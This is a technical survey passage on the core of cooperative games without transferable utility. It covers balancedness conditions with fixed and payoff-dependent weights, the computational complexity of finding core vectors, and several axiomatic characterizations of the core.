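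Bludov and Musin illustrate the fractional core by changing their example of three players who share a loss. The pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} still lose 22, 28 and 32, but all three players together now lose 100 instead of 35. The core becomes empty, but the fractional core contains (−9, −13, −19). Under this allocation, each pair loses exactly what it would lose by itself, and each player loses less than the 10, 15 or 20 they would lose alone.

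The guarantee that a fractional core exists depends on each coalition using the time of the same players whose payoffs it decides. Bludov and Musin also consider more general games, in which "firms" with arbitrary resource needs replace coalitions. In one example, two friends go hiking, and the only payoff is the height they reach. The first cannot climb above 0, while the second can reach 1,000. Using both friends' resources limits the height to 0, but the second friend then objects, so even the fractional core is empty.

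A vector in the fractional core may not be feasible unless the players can divide their time. If the partners in version A can work in only one pair at a time, each pair could work together for a third of the time while the remaining player works alone. Each player would then get 3, 2 and 1 for equal periods, an average of 2. If the players care only about this average, taking turns has the same effect as the equal lottery in version B, and (2, 2, 2) becomes a core vector. If they have to choose partners permanently, (2, 2, 2) is still not feasible, and under every feasible plan some pair would rather leave.

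## Conditions that are both necessary and sufficient

In versions A and D of the three-partner game, the grand coalition cannot achieve (2, 2, 2), so neither version is balanced. The core is empty in version A but not in version D, so the lack of balancedness does not determine whether an NTU game has an empty core.

A TU game that is not balanced has an empty core. Saad and colleagues write that the Bondareva–Shapley theorem "is also true" for NTU games, but add that balancedness is then sufficient and not necessary. Their summary table omits this qualification and lists the theorem as a necessary and sufficient condition for both kinds of game. Only sufficiency carries over to NTU games, and game theorists have looked for weaker conditions that would be necessary as well.

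### Unequal weights

In Scarf's condition, a coalition that operates for an hour takes an hour from each of its members. Billera (1968), in *On Cores and Bargaining Sets for n-Person Cooperative Games without Side Payments*, lets it take different amounts from different members. Each coalition S has a fixed weight π_i(S) ≥ 0 for each member i. At least one member of S must have a positive weight, and in the grand coalition everyone must. A family of coalitions is π-balanced if there are positive numbers λ_S such that, for every player i,

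the sum of λ_S π_i(S) over the coalitions S in the family that contain i is π_i(N).

A game is π-balanced if the grand coalition N can achieve every payoff vector that all the coalitions in some π-balanced family can secure for their members. If all the weights are 1, this is Scarf's condition. Billera adapts Scarf's proof to show that a game has a nonempty core if it is π-balanced for at least one choice of weights.

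Version D passes this test. Suppose each player has an hour, and an hour of {2,3} takes all of player 2's hour but only twenty minutes of player 3's. Likewise, let an hour of {3,1} take all of player 1's hour and twenty minutes of player 3's, and let all other weights be 1. Neither pair can operate for more than an hour, so together they use at most forty minutes of player 3's time, and player 3 must spend the rest alone or in N. If the family contains N, there is nothing to check. Otherwise it contains {3}, so x₃ is at most 1. No pair gives player 1 or player 2 more than 3, so x is at most (3, 3, 1), which N can achieve.

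Similar weights exist for every game that has a nonempty core and in which each coalition smaller than N has a single best vector, as in a hedonic game. Let x\* be a core vector. Since a smaller coalition S does not block x\*, x\* gives some member of S at least as much as S could. Let the weights for S use only this member's time. Now suppose a π-balanced family can secure x. If the family includes N, then N can achieve x. Otherwise, each player's time goes to some coalition in the family that gives the player no more than x\* does, so x lies at or below x\* and N can achieve it. When each smaller coalition has a single best vector, the existence of suitable weights is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a nonempty core.

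Billera proves another exact result for games in which every payoff set is a half-space with its own slope,

V(S) = {x : the sum of π_i(S)x_i over the members i of S is at most v(S)}.

Billera interprets π_i(S) − 1 as a tax rate. For each unit that player i receives, the coalition spends another π_i(S) − 1 units, perhaps because i lives far from the others. In TU games, this tax rate is zero. With these weights, the core is non-empty exactly when the sum of λ_S v(S) is at most v(N) for every π-balanced family. Billera also shows that suitable weights exist whenever the core is non-empty, V(N) is a half-space with positive weights, and the other payoff sets are convex.

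### A core that no fixed weights detect

Billera also found a game with a core that is π-balanced for no choice of weights. Predtetchinski and Herings (2004), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Non-emptiness of the Core*, give it in this form:

| Coalition | What it can achieve |
|---|---|
| {1,2} | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 |
| N | x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 and x₃ ≤ 0 |
| Any other | At most 0 for each member |

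The pair {1,2} blocks any payoff vector that gives its members less than 2 in total, and the grand coalition N can give each of them at most 1. The only vector in the core is therefore (1, 1, 0).

To see why all fixed weights fail, we can choose the units of time so that N takes one hour from each player. If {1,2} takes the same amount from both its members, the family {1,2}, {3} is π-balanced and can secure (2, 0, 0), which N cannot achieve. If {1,2} takes more from player 1, player 1's hour runs out first and player 2 can spend the remaining time alone, so the family {1,2}, {2}, {3} is π-balanced and can also secure (2, 0, 0). If {1,2} takes more from player 2, the same argument works with (0, 2, 0) and player 1 spending the remaining time alone.

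However, this game is not superadditive. The pair can secure (2, 0) and player 3 can secure 0, but N cannot secure (2, 0, 0). If V(N) also contained every vector with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 and x₃ ≤ 0, Scarf's equal weights would be enough.

Another example, in *Payoff-dependent Balancedness and Cores* (Bonnisseau and Iehlé, 2007), has the same limitation. Each player can get 1 alone, a pair can give one member up to 2 if the other gets at most 1, and N can divide a total of 3. The only core vector is (1, 1, 1), and no fixed weights work. But {1,2} can secure (2, 1) and player 3 can secure 1, for a total of 4, which is more than N can divide.

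A modified version of their game shows that fixed weights can fail even when the game is superadditive. Each player gets 0 alone, and the pairs are unchanged. N can achieve (1, 1, 1), the six vectors that give the players 2, 1 and 0 in some order, and every vector below any of these. The game is now superadditive, and (1, 1, 1) is in the core because no coalition can give all its members more than 1.

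The triangle that represents balanced families shows why every choice of weights fails. The corners still represent the single players, but the point for a pair can now lie anywhere on its side of the triangle, closer to the member with the larger weight. The point for N can lie anywhere inside. A family is π-balanced if N's point is a weighted average of the family's points, with positive weights. The lines between the three pairs' points cut the triangle into four parts, and N's point must lie in at least one of them:

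- If it lies in the middle part, some or all of the pairs form a π-balanced family. All three can secure their parts of (2, 1, 1), which N cannot achieve.
- If it lies in player 1's corner, some or all of {1}, {1,2} and {3,1} form a π-balanced family. All three can secure their parts of (0, 2, 2), which N cannot achieve. The other two corners are similar.

### Weights that depend on the payoffs

Predtetchinski and Herings solve the problem by letting the weights depend on the proposed payoff vector. A rule Π assigns to each vector x a set Π(x) of possible weights for all the coalitions. Each coalition's weights sum to 1, and zero weights are allowed in N as well. The set Π(x) must be non-empty and convex, and the rule must have a closed graph, which means that if payoff vectors converge to x and weights chosen from their sets also converge, the limiting weights belong to Π(x). The game is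 Π-balanced if N can achieve x whenever there is a family of coalitions, balanced with some weights in Π(x), in which each coalition can secure the payoffs in x for its members. They prove that the core of an NTU game is non-empty if and only if the game is Π-balanced for some rule Π.

A simple rule works for the modified game. Let each pair put all its weight on the member who gets less at x. If both get the same, Π(x) contains every division of the weight between them. N weights everyone equally. Suppose a balanced family without N can secure x, and consider a player with the highest payoff. If the family includes the coalition of this player alone, the payoff is at most 0, so nobody gets more than 0. Otherwise some pair in the family must put weight on this player, which is possible only if the partner gets the same payoff. Since a pair cannot give both its members more than 1, nobody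 gets more than 1. In either case, N can achieve x.

Predtetchinski and Herings treat Billera's example in much the same way. At (2, 0, 0), under their rule, {1,2} must use more of player 2's time than of player 1's. Player 1 must then spend the leftover time in other coalitions smaller than N, none of which can give player 1 more than 0.

The proof that Π-balancedness is sufficient follows the covering argument for Scarf's theorem, but the weights vary from point to point. Kakutani's theorem, which requires the convex sets and the closed graph, gives a payoff vector that no coalition blocks and that every coalition in a suitably balanced family can achieve. Π-balancedness then ensures that N can achieve it too.

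For the other direction, suppose x\* is a core vector. Given any vector x and coalition S, raise or lower the payoffs of all members of S by the same amount until they reach the frontier of V(S), and call the result g_S(x). Neither of the frontier points g_S(x) and g_S(x\*) gives every member of S more than the other does. There are therefore weights that give the two points the same weighted total:

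π(S)·g_S(x) = π(S)·g_S(x\*).

Here π(S)·y is the sum of π_i(S)y_i over the members of S. Let Π(x) be the set of weights that satisfy this equation for every S, including N.

Now suppose a family balanced with such weights can secure x. For each S in the family, moving x to the frontier of V(S) cannot lower payoffs, because S can already secure x. Moving x\* to the frontier cannot raise payoffs, because S does not block x\*. Therefore

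π(S)·x ≤ π(S)·g_S(x) = π(S)·g_S(x\*) ≤ π(S)·x\*.

Multiplying by λ_S and adding over the family gives π(N)·x ≤ π(N)·x\*. Since x\* is on the frontier of V(N), the right side equals π(N)·g_N(x). The weighted total of x is therefore at most that of g_N(x). Because g_N(x) differs from x by the same amount for every player, x lies on or below the frontier, and N can achieve it.

### A characterization, but a poor test

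This proof builds the weights from x\*, so using it to show that a core is non-empty requires already having a core vector. The theorem also provides no practical way to show that a core is empty, because there are infinitely many rules to try and an untried one might work. In a TU game, by contrast, one balanced family that violates the Bondareva–Shapley inequality is enough to show that the core is empty, and there are only finitely many minimal balanced families to check.

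Work in this area often starts from a core vector. *A New Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Nonemptiness of the Core* (Abe, 2018) does this for TU games. In Abe's example, single players get 0, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} get 6, 5 and 4, and N gets 9. He takes the core vector (5, 3, 1) and splits the game into three simpler games, worth 5, 3 and 1 to N, each with one indispensable player. Abe's condition also needs a core vector to construct the decomposition, but for TU games the Bondareva–Shapley inequalities provide a separate test of whether the core is nonempty.

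For convex payoff sets, Billera has a more explicit condition. Let h_S(w) be the largest weighted total that S can achieve with weights w. The core is non-empty if and only if each coalition S smaller than N has weights π(S), with h_S(π(S)) finite, such that

h_N(Σ λ_S π(S)) ≥ Σ λ_S h_S(π(S)) for all non-negative numbers λ_S,

where both sums run over the coalitions smaller than N. The weights for N are no longer fixed in advance, but result from combining those of the smaller coalitions. This is enough to handle the game with core vector (1, 1, 0). If {1,2} weights its members equally, with a weight of 1 each, it can reach a total of 2, while the other coalitions smaller than N can reach only 0. If {1,2} enters the combination with factor λ, players 1 and 2 each have a combined weight of at least λ. N can give them 1 each, so its weighted total is at least 2λ, as required. Once someone has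 proposed weights, we can check the inequalities without knowing a core vector. But Billera's proof that suitable weights exist also starts from a core vector, and separates it from each V(S) with a half-space.

Keiding and Thorlund-Petersen (1987) gave an earlier characterization that avoids variable weights by changing the game. They enlarge the payoff sets of coalitions smaller than N and leave V(N) unchanged. Larger sets make blocking easier, so any core vector of the enlarged game is also in the core of the original. They show that a game has a non-empty core exactly when some enlargement satisfies a weaker form of π-balancedness, or is a limit of games that do. The weaker form applies only to payoff vectors that certain coalitions cannot block. Bonnisseau and Iehlé simplify this by considering only the vectors that no coalition can block.

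For Billera's example, Predtetchinski and Herings raise the reservation payoffs of players 1 and 2 from 0 to 1. Only vectors that give both players at least 1 then need testing, and any such vector that {1,2} can secure gives them exactly 1 each. The enlarged game passes the test, but the new reservation payoffs equal these players' payoffs in the core vector (1, 1, 0).

### Choosing among core vectors

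Conditions with variable weights are more useful when the problem suggests a rule for choosing them. Bonnisseau and Iehlé, independently of Predtetchinski and Herings, developed a closely related condition called payoff-dependent balancedness. Each coalition's weights again depend on the payoff vector, but a separate rule ψ can set the weights that the family of coalitions must balance against. The condition needs testing only at payoff vectors that some coalition can secure and none can block.

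Bonnisseau and Iehlé's theorem gives a core vector at which the coalitions that can secure their members' parts are balanced according to the chosen rule. Different rules can therefore select different core vectors. They use this to derive a result by Reny and Wooders about "partnered" core vectors, in which no player depends one-sidedly on another. Among the coalitions that can secure their members' parts of a partnered vector x, if every one that contains player i also contains player j, then every one that contains j also contains i.

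In version C of the three-partner game, (2.5, 2, 2) is in the core but is not partnered, because player 1 needs player 2 but player 2 does not need player 1. Only {1,2}, {2,3} and N can secure these payoffs for their members. Both of the coalitions that contain player 1 also contain player 2, while player 2 can get the same payoff with player 3 in {2,3}. At (2.5, 2.5, 2.5), only N can secure the payoffs, so all three players need one another and the vector is partnered. Reny and Wooders show that every balanced game has a partnered core vector.

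In one application, *Non-emptiness of the Fuzzy Core for Exchange Economies with Discontinuous Utility* studies traders whose utilities may jump. It considers allocations that remain stable even if traders can join a blocking coalition with only part of their resources. The fractions they contribute provide natural weights. The main assumption is that for any unstable allocation, there is a fixed list of objections, one per coalition, such that each unstable allocation nearby is open to at least one objection on the list.

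If every allocation were unstable, finitely many such lists would cover all the feasible allocations. The proof builds an NTU game from the objections on these lists, using the traders' fractions as weights. If utilities are quasi-concave, this game is payoff-dependent balanced, so it has a core vector. That vector yields a feasible allocation that none of the listed objections can defeat, which is a contradiction. Because the weights come from the economic problem, the proof doesn't require knowing a stable allocation beforehand.

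### How hard is it to compute?

A game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, which is more than a billion for thirty players. In a TU game, each coalition adds one linear inequality to the core's definition. In an NTU game, it may add a choice between inequalities, such as "x₁ ≥ 3 or x₂ ≥ 2". Martínez Mori and Toriello show that when the core of one of their linear production games is non-empty, it is a finite union of polytopes, and that a mixed-integer program can describe it with one such choice per coalition. They expect this to be impractical, because there are too many coalitions and a single V(S) may need very many inequalities. They therefore develop a cutting-plane algorithm, which adds constraints gradually instead of listing them all at the start.

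Saad and colleagues report that deciding whether a core is non-empty is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose positive answers have short, easily checked proofs. They attribute this to the exponential number of constraints and say the same of NTU games. But the number of constraints doesn't by itself make the problem hard, because computer scientists measure running time against the length of the input. If the input lists v(S) for every coalition of a TU game, it is about as long as the linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The difficulty arises when a short description, such as a network or a table of resources, determines the payoffs of exponentially many coalitions.

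For a balanced game, the answer to the decision problem is always yes, but someone still has to find a core vector. Scarf's method relies on a combinatorial result known as Scarf's lemma, which *Scarf is Ppad-Complete* (2008) restates as a search problem. The input consists of two tables like those in his algorithm, with players as rows and coalitions' payoff vectors as columns, and a target vector. The task is to select as many columns as there are rows so that two conditions hold:

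- In the first table, non-negative multiples of the selected columns add up to the target. This makes the coalitions balanced.
- For every column of the second table, there is a row in which its entry is no larger than any selected entry. This means that each coalition has a member who would not gain by blocking.

The lemma guarantees a solution, but finding one is PPAD-complete. The standard problem in PPAD, End of the Line, concerns a network of one-way links in which each point has at most one link in and one link out. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find another start or an end. One must exist, but the network may be exponentially larger than its description, a short program that gives each point's neighbours.

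*Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems* shows that, unless every PPAD problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, no algorithm can find even approximate core vectors in time polynomial in both the input length and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. The proof starts from a game in which each blogger divides a blog between original and copied material, has preferences over whose material to use, and can copy no more from another blogger than that person has written. An equilibrium always exists, but finding one is as hard as any PPAD problem, and a fast method for finding core vectors could also be used to find these equilibria.

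Martínez Mori and Toriello point out that this result applies to games whose input explicitly lists the coalitions and their best outcomes. They prove that for games with short descriptions, even recognizing a core vector can be co-NP-complete. Their proof, in a version dated July 2026, uses an NP-complete matching problem. Given three groups of n people each and a list of possible teams with one person from every group, the problem is to decide whether n of these teams can include everyone exactly once.

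The proof turns every person and every team into a player with one unit of a resource. Each team also becomes a public good that its three members and the team's own player value especially highly. One additional good gives every player a utility of exactly 1 if all the players spend their resources on it. The valuations ensure that a coalition can block this outcome only if it consists of all 3n people and n teams that together include each person exactly once. A fast way to confirm that (1, …, 1) is in the core would therefore also quickly confirm that no such selection of teams exists.

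Proposed solutions to any problem in PPAD can be checked quickly. For these compactly described games, finding a core vector is therefore not in PPAD unless P = co-NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. The theorem leaves open whether some core vectors are easy to recognize. Martínez Mori and Toriello conjecture that a stronger version of the theorem holds for all core vectors, but when they tried to adapt the construction so that (1, …, 1) would be the only core vector, they met combinatorial difficulties that they have not resolved.

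## Axioms that single out the core

To apply the definition by blocking, we check one payoff vector in one game at a time. An axiomatic characterization instead starts from all possible solutions, where a solution is a rule σ that assigns to every game (N, V) in some class a possibly empty set σ(N, V) of vectors from V(N). Each axiom is a requirement on σ, and by the theorem, exactly one rule meets all of them.

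Hart points out that a definition can always serve as its own axiom, but theorists prefer more basic axioms with an intuitive meaning. Many of these axioms connect different games, such as the games before and after some players leave, which the definition by blocking does not do. Comparing axioms also shows how rival solutions differ. In TU games, for example, Sobolev characterized the prenucleolus, the vector that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. His axioms and Peleg's axioms for the core both include a condition called consistency, but Sobolev also requires a single vector in every game, while Peleg allows many vectors and requires individual rationality.

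### Paying some players and continuing without them

Suppose the players have agreed on x, and everyone outside a coalition S takes their payoff and leaves. The members of S now face a smaller game, called a reduced game. In the version named after Davis and Maschler, they can still hire any of the departed players by paying them what they get in x:

- S as a whole can achieve y if y, together with the departed players' payoffs in x, belongs to V(N).
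- A smaller coalition T within S can achieve y if there is a group Q of departed players, possibly empty, such that y together with Q's payoffs in x belongs to V(T ∪ Q).

If player 3 leaves version C of the three-partner game with 2.5 from the payoff vector (2.5, 2.5, 2.5), players 1 and 2 can still get 2.5 each together. Player 1 could also get 2 by hiring player 3, who can get up to 3 in that partnership. Player 2 cannot hire player 3, who can get only 2 with player 2, less than 2.5. Player 2 therefore has a reservation payoff of 1. The vector (2.5, 2.5) is in the core of this reduced game.

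A solution has the reduced game property, or is consistent, if for every x it contains, the solution of each reduced game contains the remaining players' part of x. The remaining players then have no reason to renegotiate.

Peleg (1985), in *An axiomatization of the core of cooperative games without side payments*, shows that the core is the only solution that satisfies non-emptiness, individual rationality, the reduced game property and its converse on the class of NTU games with a non-empty core, assuming non-levelness and at least three potential players. The converse states that if x is group rational and, for every pair of players, the solution of the reduced game contains that pair's part of x, then the solution of the original game contains x. If there are infinitely many potential players, the first three axioms are enough.

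Group rationality is not among Peleg's axioms because it follows from individual rationality and consistency. Suppose σ(N, V) contains a vector x that all the players could improve on together. If everyone except player i leaves with their payoffs in x, player i can get more than x_i in the one-player game that remains. By consistency, the solution of that game contains x_i, which violates individual rationality.

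A similar argument shows that σ contains only core vectors. Suppose a coalition S smaller than N blocks x. Take a player i in S and a player j outside it, and consider the reduced game on {i, j}. Since S can make all its members better off, player i can cooperate with the rest of S, leave them with their payoffs in x, and get more than x_i. This again violates individual rationality, this time in the reduced game. Albizuri and Sudhölter (2014) use this argument for TU games in *On the Core of Games with Communication Structures*, but it also works without transfers.

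To show that σ also contains every core vector x, the proof adds a new player and constructs a larger game whose only core vector gives x to the original players and 0 to the newcomer. Since σ is non-empty and contains only core vectors, it must contain this one. When the newcomer leaves with 0, the reduced game is the original game, so x is in σ(N, V) by consistency. If the number of potential players is finite, no newcomer is available for the game in which they all take part. The proof then adds a newcomer only to games with one or two players and uses the converse property for larger games, so three potential players are enough.

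### When a partner gains nothing

Without non-levelness, the core can fail to be consistent in this sense. Bhattacharya shows this with two players who get 0 alone and up to 2 each together. The payoff vector (1, 2) is in the core because player 2 cannot gain. But if player 2 leaves with 2, player 1 can still cooperate with player 2 in the reduced game, give player 2 that amount, and get 2. Player 1's reservation payoff in the reduced game is therefore 2, so a payoff of 1 is not in that game's core.

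The failure arises because a player in the reduced game can cooperate with someone who gains nothing, but a blocking coalition cannot include anyone who gains nothing. Under non-levelness this difference disappears, and so does the difference between the core and the strict core.

The only core vector of version B, (2, 2, 2), fails the same test. If player 3 leaves with 2, player 2 can hire player 3 for exactly 2 and get 3, so the remaining players' part, (2, 2), is not in the core of the reduced game.

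### Keiding's alternative, and a theorem for all TU games

Keiding characterized the core in 1986 without using consistency. He introduced an axiom called antimonotonicity, which requires every vector in the solution to remain in it when coalitions smaller than N become weaker and V(N) stays the same, though new vectors may be added. The core satisfies this axiom because weakened coalitions cannot block any vector they could not block before.

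Llerena and Rafels show how antimonotonicity forces core vectors into the solution of a TU game. They take a core vector x and raise the value of each coalition to the total its members get in x. In the new game, no coalition gains anything by cooperating, so a further axiom, modularity, requires x to be the only solution. Restoring the original values raises no smaller coalition's value and leaves the value of N the same, so by antimonotonicity x is also in the solution of the original game.

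Their full system also uses a form of consistency and limits each player's payoff to the most that the player adds to any coalition. If antimonotonicity applies to the capped values used to describe the D-core, instead of the original values, the same system characterizes the D-core.

Sudhölter and Hwang (2001), in *Axiomatizations of the core on the universal domain and other natural domains*, characterize the core on all TU games, including those with an empty core, provided there are at least five potential players. Three of their seven axioms concern reduced games. Two of these are converse consistency and consistency when only one or two players remain. Under the third, reconfirmation, if the remaining players replace their part of a payoff vector in the solution with any vector in the solution of their reduced game, the combined vector must also belong to the solution of the original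 game.

The other four axioms are:

- Renaming the players does not affect the solution.
- Changing the common unit of payoff, or adding a constant to a player's payoffs, changes the solution vectors in the same way.
- The solution is always a bounded set.
- The solution is non-empty for the two-player game in which every coalition has value 0.

Neither individual nor group rationality is on this list, although both follow from the theorem. The argument for group rationality is short. In a one-player game with value 0, changing the unit of payoff leaves the game unchanged, so it must also leave the solution unchanged. If the solution contained −1, it would also contain −2, −3 and so on, and be unbounded. It can therefore contain only 0, and in a one-player game with value w it can contain only w. When everyone except player i leaves, consistency requires player i to receive everything that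 remains of v(N).

Sudhölter and Hwang extend their system to NTU games, where, as Albizuri and Sudhölter explain, reconfirmation has to be weaker. In a TU game, any two core vectors of the reduced game give the remaining players the same total. Without transfers, replacing one such vector with another might allow a coalition that includes departed players to block.

### Bhattacharya's four axioms

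Bhattacharya characterizes the core on the whole class of NTU games that meet the basic conditions on payoff sets, including boundedness above the reservation payoffs. The theorem requires neither non-levelness nor balancedness. It uses a different reduced game, in which the remaining players cannot hire those who left. Suppose the players have agreed on x and only the members of S stay:

- If V(S) contains their part of x, written x_S, they can renegotiate and achieve anything in V(S).
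- If V(S) does not contain x_S, they can keep x_S or take less.
- In both cases, each smaller coalition T within S can still achieve V(T).

For example, suppose player 1 leaves at (2, 2, 2) in version B. Players 2 and 3 can achieve (2, 2) by themselves, so their feasible set in the reduced game is V({2,3}), whose best vector is (3, 2). Player 3 cannot get more than 2, so (2, 2) is in the core of the reduced game.

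The four axioms are:

- **Pareto optimality:** Every vector in σ(N, V) is group rational.
- **Non-emptiness for single-player games:** If there is only one player, σ(N, V) is not empty.
- **Strong secession consistency:** If σ(N, V) contains x, then for every coalition S, the solution of the reduced game on S contains x_S.
- **Converse strong secession consistency:** If x is group rational and, for every coalition S smaller than N, the solution of the reduced game on S contains x_S, then σ(N, V) contains x.

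The converse should apply only to games with at least two players. A one-player game has no smaller coalition to check, so without this restriction the converse would imply the second axiom.

The core satisfies the first two axioms by definition. For the third, let x be in the core. Coalitions smaller than S have the same payoff sets as before, so they still cannot block. S also cannot block, because its payoff set is either V(S), as before, or contains nothing better than x_S. For the fourth, suppose a coalition S smaller than N blocked x. V(S) would then contain x_S, so S could achieve everything in V(S) in the reduced game and would block x_S there too.

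Two lemmas show that no other solution satisfies all four axioms.

*Lemma 1. If σ satisfies Pareto optimality and strong secession consistency, it selects only core vectors.* Suppose σ(N, V) contains x, but x is not in the core. By Pareto optimality, N does not block x, so some smaller coalition S does. Then x_S lies in the interior of V(S), and S can achieve all of V(S) in the reduced game. By consistency, the solution of the reduced game contains x_S. But all members of S could gain in that game, which contradicts Pareto optimality.

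*Lemma 2. If σ satisfies Pareto optimality, non-emptiness for single-player games and the converse, it contains every core vector.* The proof is by induction on the number of players. With one player, σ is non-empty and by Pareto optimality contains only b₁, the only core vector. Suppose the lemma holds for all games with fewer than n players, and let x be a core vector of a game with n players. For every smaller coalition S, the core of the reduced game on S contains x_S, as shown above, so by the induction hypothesis the solution of that game does too. Since x is group rational, the converse implies that x is in σ(N, V).

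Here group rationality is an axiom and individual rationality follows, the reverse of Peleg's system. The proof is Lemma 1 with a single player as S. If x gives player i less than b_i, player i could achieve x_i alone, so the reduced game on {i} has the original set V({i}). Consistency requires the reduced game's solution to contain x_i, but Pareto optimality allows only b_i.

None of the four axioms is redundant. Bhattacharya gives a rule that violates each one but satisfies the other three:

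| Rule | The axiom it violates |
|---|---|
| All feasible individually rational vectors | Pareto optimality |
| The empty set in every game | Non-emptiness for single-player games |
| All group rational vectors | Strong secession consistency |
| The core with one player, otherwise the empty set | Converse strong secession consistency |

A second theorem keeps Pareto optimality and strong secession consistency but replaces the other two axioms with a weak form of continuity, Keiding's antimonotonicity and another non-emptiness condition. This condition requires the solution for N to be non-empty if N can achieve an individually rational vector and the solution is empty in the game restricted to every smaller coalition of two or more players.

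To show that σ contains a core vector x, Bhattacharya lets N achieve a new vector that gives everyone slightly more than x, and raises each player's reservation payoff to what that vector gives the player. No coalition of intermediate size then has a solution vector, because it could have used such a vector to block x. The new vector is the only core vector, so by Lemma 1 and the non-emptiness condition it is the solution. By antimonotonicity, it remains in the solution when the reservation payoffs return to their original levels. As the increase shrinks to zero, the new vector converges to x, so x is in σ(N, V) by continuity.

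The small increase matters when non-levelness does not hold. In the two-player game with core vector (1, 2), raising the reservation payoffs to 1 and 2 would leave every vector (t, 2) with t from 1 to 2 in the core, so non-emptiness would not ensure that the solution contains (1, 2).

### Empty cores and departing players

Bhattacharya's axioms require the solution to be non-empty only in games with a single player, so they single out the empty set in version A of the three-partner game. Peleg requires a non-empty solution in every game, but considers only games with a non-empty core, so the theorem does not help to decide which games have one. Sudhölter and Peleg distinguish two ways to use the core. One treats its members as outcomes that should not be rejected, which allows other outcomes to be acceptable too. The other rejects every outcome outside the core, and they argue that the core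 should not be used this way in games where it is empty.

Requiring non-emptiness for all NTU games leads to a different solution. Arribillaga (2016), in *Axiomatizing core extensions on NTU games*, shows that non-emptiness, individual rationality, a generalized form of consistency and an independence condition together characterize the aspiration core. Like the fractional core, the aspiration core allows cooperation through overlapping families of coalitions. If only partitions may support a solution, these axioms characterize Guesnerie and Oddou's c-core.

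The axioms about departing players are also open to dispute. In the Davis–Maschler reduced game, several of those who stay can count on the same departed player. When player 3 leaves (2, 2, 2) in version B, the reservation payoffs are 2 for player 1 and 3 for player 2. Both payoffs depend on hiring player 3, who can work in only one pair. Bhattacharya's reduced game avoids this by excluding the departed players, but those who stay may then keep payoffs they could not produce. When player 3 leaves (2.5, 2.5, 2.5) in version C, players 1 and 2 keep 2.5 each, although without player 3 they cannot both get more than 2.

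Bhattacharya calls the two ideas of departure "quite opposite", but the core satisfies both forms of consistency on Peleg's class of games. The choice between the two forms therefore matters mainly where payoff sets have level stretches.

Other axioms keep all the players in the game. *Invariance with respect to Re-Evaluations of Coalitional Power* (de Clippel, 2003) requires a reasonable agreement x to remain reasonable if coalitions can buy the cooperation of outsiders by paying them according to x, and characterizes the core as the largest individually rational solution with this property. *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms* (2025) describes work by Kaneko and Nakada (2025), who instead turn the players who would have left into null players, who add nothing to any coalition. They propose three consistency axioms of this kind and characterize the core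 with each.
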